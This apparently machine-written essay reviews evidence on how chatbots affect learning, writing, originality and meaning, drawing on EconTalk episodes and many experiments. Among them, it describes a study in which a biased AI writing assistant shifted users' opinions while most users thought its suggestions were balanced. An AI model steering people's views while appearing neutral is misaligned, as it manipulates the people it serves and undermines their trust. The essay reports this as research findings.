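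Smith's and Cowen's comparisons are more compatible than they first appear. People enjoyed social media and came to regret it, and they resented factories that made their descendants rich. Early feelings about a technology, whether Roberts's delight or other people's dread, are therefore poor evidence of how it will turn out. The correlation doesn't settle the question either. If it compares countries, as such figures usually do, it mostly reflects the difference between poor and rich ones. That is an excellent reason for a poor country to want growth, but it is much weaker evidence that a rich country would be better off with more goods and less work that people find worthwhile.

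### Too much meaning

In July 2026 Cowen gave a fuller answer about meaning than he had given Roberts, telling Google DeepMind's staff that people will have too much of it for a long time. "We'll be drenched in meaning," he said, because AI will force humanity to rebuild all its institutions, from charities and think tanks to film studios, and the stakes will be enormous. He was not sure that people would do it well, and gave the example of Buffalo, New York, which has gorgeous buildings from before 1940 and, in his opinion, horrible ones from after the war. He also expected the rebuilding to be slow, since America took forty years to make the best use of electricity.

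Cowen expects people to have more leisure in the long run. It would come in one long stretch after years of intense work, an exaggerated version of retirement today. He joked about people ending up with a flute to play and a sheep to pet.

Throughout the talk, Cowen treats meaning as nearly the same thing as drama. A translator who has to learn a new trade every three years would have plenty of drama but might still feel that none of it was leading anywhere. Roberts had asked whether people would be able to grow in their work, and high stakes don't guarantee that. Cowen also only postpones the question of what to do with the leisure if it does eventually arrive.

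Cowen was more persuasive about art and ideas. He said AI may surpass people at logic, but audiences care that Hegel and Adam Smith were human, and that Taylor Swift sings about love as a woman who has just got married. That partly answers the fear about authorship that Roberts voiced in 2023, provided the audience can tell who made the work. But Cowen expects this world to support fewer creators, each of them more important, and far fewer professional intellectuals. He guessed that 85% of people would be delighted to hear that life was going to be less about reading books.

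### Autumn 2026

Those people alarm James Marriott, who returned to the show on 21 September 2026. According to EconTalk, he argued that societies are coming to resemble those that existed before literacy, and that giving up reading endangers democracy. Penguin Random House, which publishes his book on the subject, *The New Dark Ages*, describes university students who can't read the books their classes assign. Marriott mainly blames the smartphone. In The Common Reader's review of the book, *The Death of Print and the End of Democracy?*, AI is last in a list of suspected causes that starts with radio. If he is right about phones, some of the damage that people now blame on chatbots began before ChatGPT, and banning chatbots from the classroom would not undo it.

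Two weeks earlier, on 7 September, Roberts and the education expert Daisy Christodoulou had discussed the history of examinations, from the Chinese civil service exam to Victorian Britain. They also discussed the Taiping Rebellion, whose leader had repeatedly failed the civil service exam before starting a war that killed millions of people. Cowen's locked room belongs to the same tradition of testing what someone can do without help, and the history suggests that high-stakes tests can also do harm.

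On 9 November, Walter Isaacson, the biographer of Steve Jobs and Elon Musk, said in EconTalk's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026) that the people building AI feel trapped in a race that none of them can pause. He said many of them regard humility and empathy as handicaps, and he worried that they are putting their talent into autonomous agents that leave humans out. He traced the argument to Alan Turing, who asked whether machines could think, and Ada Lovelace, who had written a century earlier that a computing engine could not originate anything. Hoffman's optimism depends on people using AI to remake the world, so it would look much weaker if Isaacson is right about what the companies are building.

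Cowen was back a week later, on 16 November, to talk about Michel de Montaigne, the sixteenth-century French essayist. EconTalk introduced the episode by asking whether Cowen might become immortal because AI has digested everything he has said. In February, Cowen had told Roberts that he now writes partly for the AIs, which he called his best readers, and that he wants them to have a model of how he thinks. Montaigne wrote so that his friends and relatives could remember him after his death, but he also said that writing his book had shaped him as much as he had shaped the book.

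## What experiments show about chatbots, learning and originality

### Better practice, worse exams

Researchers can test part of Jacob Howland's warning about atrophy by giving students a chatbot, taking it away and seeing what they can do alone. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave hints but not the answer, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. The rest had no AI.

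GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. Everyone then sat an exam without AI, and the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than those who had never had a chatbot. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of trials that end in an unaided test, puts that loss at 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile. For GPT Tutor the difference was 0.01, which is practically nothing. Its hints prevented the harm, but the students who used it learned no more than those without AI.

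The students failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they had, so this isn't strictly atrophy. The chatbots also covered only about 15% of the year's mathematics, so the trial can't show what years of use would do. The result is still a problem for Tyler Cowen's plans, because he expects students to stay with the ordinary chatbot, which was the harmful one in the trial.

A trial in Munich, described in the same review, found neither harm nor benefit to learning. In it, 452 programming students did a 90-minute exercise with a tutoring chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or neither. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither learned more than the control group, and ordinary ChatGPT did no worse than the tutor. One short exercise may be too little to help or hurt anyone much.

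The more encouraging results come from courses that teachers designed around AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compares AI classes with control classes, adjusting for how each had done in the past. Students mostly took their exams on paper under supervision, and those in the AI classes gained 0.32 standard deviations, roughly a move from the middle of the class to the 63rd percentile. The estimate is imprecise (the plausible range is 0.06 to 0.59), and it includes any gains from instructors rethinking their teaching.

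Two other trials compared AI with human teaching. For *StudentBench* (2026), researchers gave students an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor before a test on material from the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), a trial at Harvard, students learned more in less time from a purpose-built AI tutor than from a well-designed class. But KQED reported that staff supervised the "at-home" sessions over Zoom, so students couldn't skip them unnoticed. Neither trial tested what students get from one another, which is what Roberts values most in a seminar.

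*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, reports a trial with 770 high-school students in Taipei who took a five-month Python course. All the students had the same chatbot, which held back answers until they had made a real effort. Half worked through a fixed series of problems. For the other half, an algorithm chose the next problem based on their code and their conversations with the chatbot. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI, and beginners accounted for nearly all of the gain. Because every student had the chatbot, the trial can't show whether the chatbot itself helped, but it does suggest that choosing the right next problem matters.

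The average result across studies looks good. A meta-analysis listed by Stanford SCALE in September 2026 found a benefit of 0.57 standard deviations for mathematics. Such averages need caution, though. Of the 44 studies in an earlier meta-analysis by Chung and colleagues, 31 lasted eight weeks or less, and a typical group had about 36 students.

### Fifteen minutes with the answers

Adults may do worse on their own after a single session with a chatbot. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants did twelve fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar that could give them each answer. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group got 57% right and skipped 20%, while people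 who had worked alone got 74% right and skipped 11%.

Those figures probably exaggerate the damage. The researchers excluded people who had failed most of the early problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but kept weak participants in the AI group who had copied the answers. They fixed this in the second experiment by testing participants beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group. The difference in how often the groups skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group got 76% right and the control group 89%.

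In the second experiment, how people used the chatbot seemed to matter. Most participants (61%) mainly asked for answers, and they later got 65% right. Those who asked for hints or explanations got 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints or explanations may just have been keener. Still, the result fits the hopeful side of Roberts's conversation with Howland about curiosity.

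These people could already do fractions, so this result is closer to Howland's atrophy than the Turkish result is. But Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, and the participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers. Some may have skipped problems out of annoyance at losing the sidebar. There is less evidence over longer periods. In *A Narrow Review of the Research on AI’s Negative Impacts*, alexbaxter1 summarises a randomised trial by André Barcaui in which students who had studied with ChatGPT did worse on a surprise test 45 days later.

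*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers millions of exercises on a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Students began spending less time on the problems a chatbot could most easily do for them, and they learned less from those problems. Nobody assigned the students to use AI, so other changes could have contributed, although the comparison between kinds of problem makes that less likely.

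### Does writing make people think?

Roberts told Cowen that his ability to think comes largely from his ability to write. The study people most often bring up on this subject is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, and recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Over three sessions, the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched from ChatGPT to no tools, or the reverse. Those who stopped using ChatGPT still showed reduced connectivity, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of under-engagement.

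Kosmyna told TIME that she released the paper before peer review because she feared a policymaker would soon propose a "GPT kindergarten". Critics have a strong case against relying on the paper for such decisions. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated in a *Comment on* the paper that the design needed about 159 participants. Some of the comparisons between essay topics use two to four essays per group. Kosmyna's team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without clearly explaining how they allowed for false positives. The paper's results and discussion sections also contradict each other on which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

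Stanković and colleagues also point out that people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who used nothing. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that relying on any outside tool builds up a "cognitive debt". People have little reason to remember sentences they didn't write, so the chatbot users' failure to quote their essays doesn't show that their memory was damaged. The result does fit Roberts's more modest point that writers find out what they think by writing.

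Older research supports Roberts better. In *Writing Is Not Thinking* (2026), the economist Johan Fourie cites a meta-analysis of 56 school experiments, which found that writing about science, social studies or mathematics improved learning by about 0.30 standard deviations. The experiments don't show whether the benefit came from drafting, revising or feedback, and a chatbot could take over only some of these.

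Fourie's argument depends on that distinction. Suppose a scholar has forty hours to work out an argument, and each version takes seven hours to write and one to check against the evidence. She can try five versions. If a chatbot cuts the writing to one hour, she can try twenty. Even if writing took no time, she could check only forty. Checking also depends on judgement, which she built up partly by writing. So AI can improve her paper this year but weaken the judgement she needs to check next year's.

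He therefore recommends that scholars write a rough account of the question, the evidence and what remains uncertain before asking AI for help with the language. This gives Roberts a starting point for considering the cases he put to Cowen. Using AI to polish an awkward sentence is usually safe once the writer knows what it should mean, but asking it to reorganise a draft may leave part of the argument to AI. A complete ban would also be unfair to researchers who aren't native English speakers. In Fourie's example, a good researcher from elsewhere takes three hours to write a page of English that takes a native speaker one hour.

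The advice is plausible, but Fourie admits that nobody has tested it on scholars. He describes an experiment in which 2,582 people wrote about public questions, some with an AI assistant that favoured one side. Those who used the assistant ended up about 0.4 points closer to its position on a five-point scale. Most of them thought its suggestions were balanced, and warnings made no measurable difference. Writing one's own view first might help, though reasoning privately beforehand gave little protection in the closest experiment he found, which was on persuasive stories about data.

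### Better stories that are more alike

Ian Leslie thought people were already making themselves formulaic before ChatGPT arrived. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested whether AI adds to the problem. They had 293 people write eight-sentence stories, some with plot ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories about 8% more novel when the writers could draw on up to five AI ideas than when they had no help. But the AI-assisted stories were more like one another, so readers as a group got less variety even though each writer had good reason to accept the help. The task was artificial, though, and a novelist with months to work might soon abandon the first idea.

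Later work suggests that the narrowing of ideas can continue after people stop using AI. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's use of AI, cites a 2025 experiment in which people who saw frameworks written by a language model produced a less diverse set of ideas, both while they had the frameworks and afterwards. In another 2025 study, which Fourie cites, AI suggestions moved the writing of participants in India towards Western styles and removed some of its cultural detail, a loss that writers may not notice.

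Fourie also reports a 2026 analysis of 41.3 million scientific papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. The analysis is weak evidence about chatbots, because most of the AI was older machine learning and scientists tend to use AI where data are plentiful.

Roberts's 2023 worry that readers had lost any "stamp of authorship" has some experimental support too. In hiring and investment experiments that Fourie describes, giving applicants ChatGPT made evaluators 4 to 9% less accurate at picking the stronger ones. But evaluators became more accurate at judging applicants from countries where English isn't the main language, because clumsy English had been hiding their ability.

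### New ideas from a machine

A tool can make its users' ideas more alike and still produce a new idea. In 2023 Roberts wanted to know whether a chatbot could invent a metaphor that changes how someone sees the world, and Leslie called ChatGPT's voice generic by definition. Mathematics and computer science now provide a harder test of originality than either of them had in mind.

In October 2026 Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The 3-SAT problem asks whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. Many results in computer science had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. An internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm without human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof that the complexity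 theorist Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Teppo Felin's imaginary AI adviser would have told the Wright brothers not to bother, but in this case an AI found a way to do something that much of a field had assumed was impossible.

This makes it hard to argue that language models only rearrange familiar formulas. It doesn't settle Roberts's question, because only a reader can decide whether a metaphor has changed anything, and a computer can't check that the way it can check a proof.

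In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. The Turkish students are a small-scale example of the difference, since GPT Base improved their answers but left them understanding less. Mathematicians are better placed, because they can learn from a machine's proof if they choose to study it.

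### Which skills are worth losing?

In *On the Noble Uses of AI*, the philosopher Kevin Vallier says he thinks some atrophy of skills is an acceptable trade-off. He cites calculators and adds that nobody would give up writing to improve their memory. He would let machines take over tedious work but protect people's ability to evaluate, choose and reason through hard cases. He imagines one patient who asks an AI which treatment to have and follows its answer, and another who has the AI find research, reads the papers and takes questions to her doctor. The second patient may become slower at reading dense medical papers, but she can still challenge the advice, and Howland's argument about liberty depends on that ability.

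Vallier's example of a bad trade is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had grown used to it mishandled the plane. But he also says automation has made flying far safer overall. The lesson is to keep using automation while practising the skills people need when it fails. This is harder to apply to writing, because choosing a word can be tedious but can also be when a writer notices a mistake.

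Fourie finds the same trade-off in Adam Smith, the subject of one of Roberts's books. Smith praised the division of labour for raising output, but warned that a worker who spends his life on a few simple operations becomes "as stupid and ignorant as it is possible" to become. His remedy was education, which the extra output could help pay for. Schools may not be a dependable remedy this time. Alp Sungu, a researcher on the Turkish experiment, led a 2026 study of teachers who used AI and told FutureEd that teachers, too, might be using it "as a crutch". Their students scored lower on final exams, and the drop was largest among students whose teachers had been weaker to begin with.

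None of these researchers measured character, wisdom or whether people found their lives meaningful. The nearest evidence concerns boredom. Fourie cites four experiments with 3,562 participants in which people who had worked with AI felt less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone, though another experiment found no loss of motivation. We would learn more from a twenty-year trial, but it would face the vampire problem from *Wild Problems*. People who had grown up with chatbots might well say their lives were full of meaning, but they would be judging by tastes the chatbots had helped to form.
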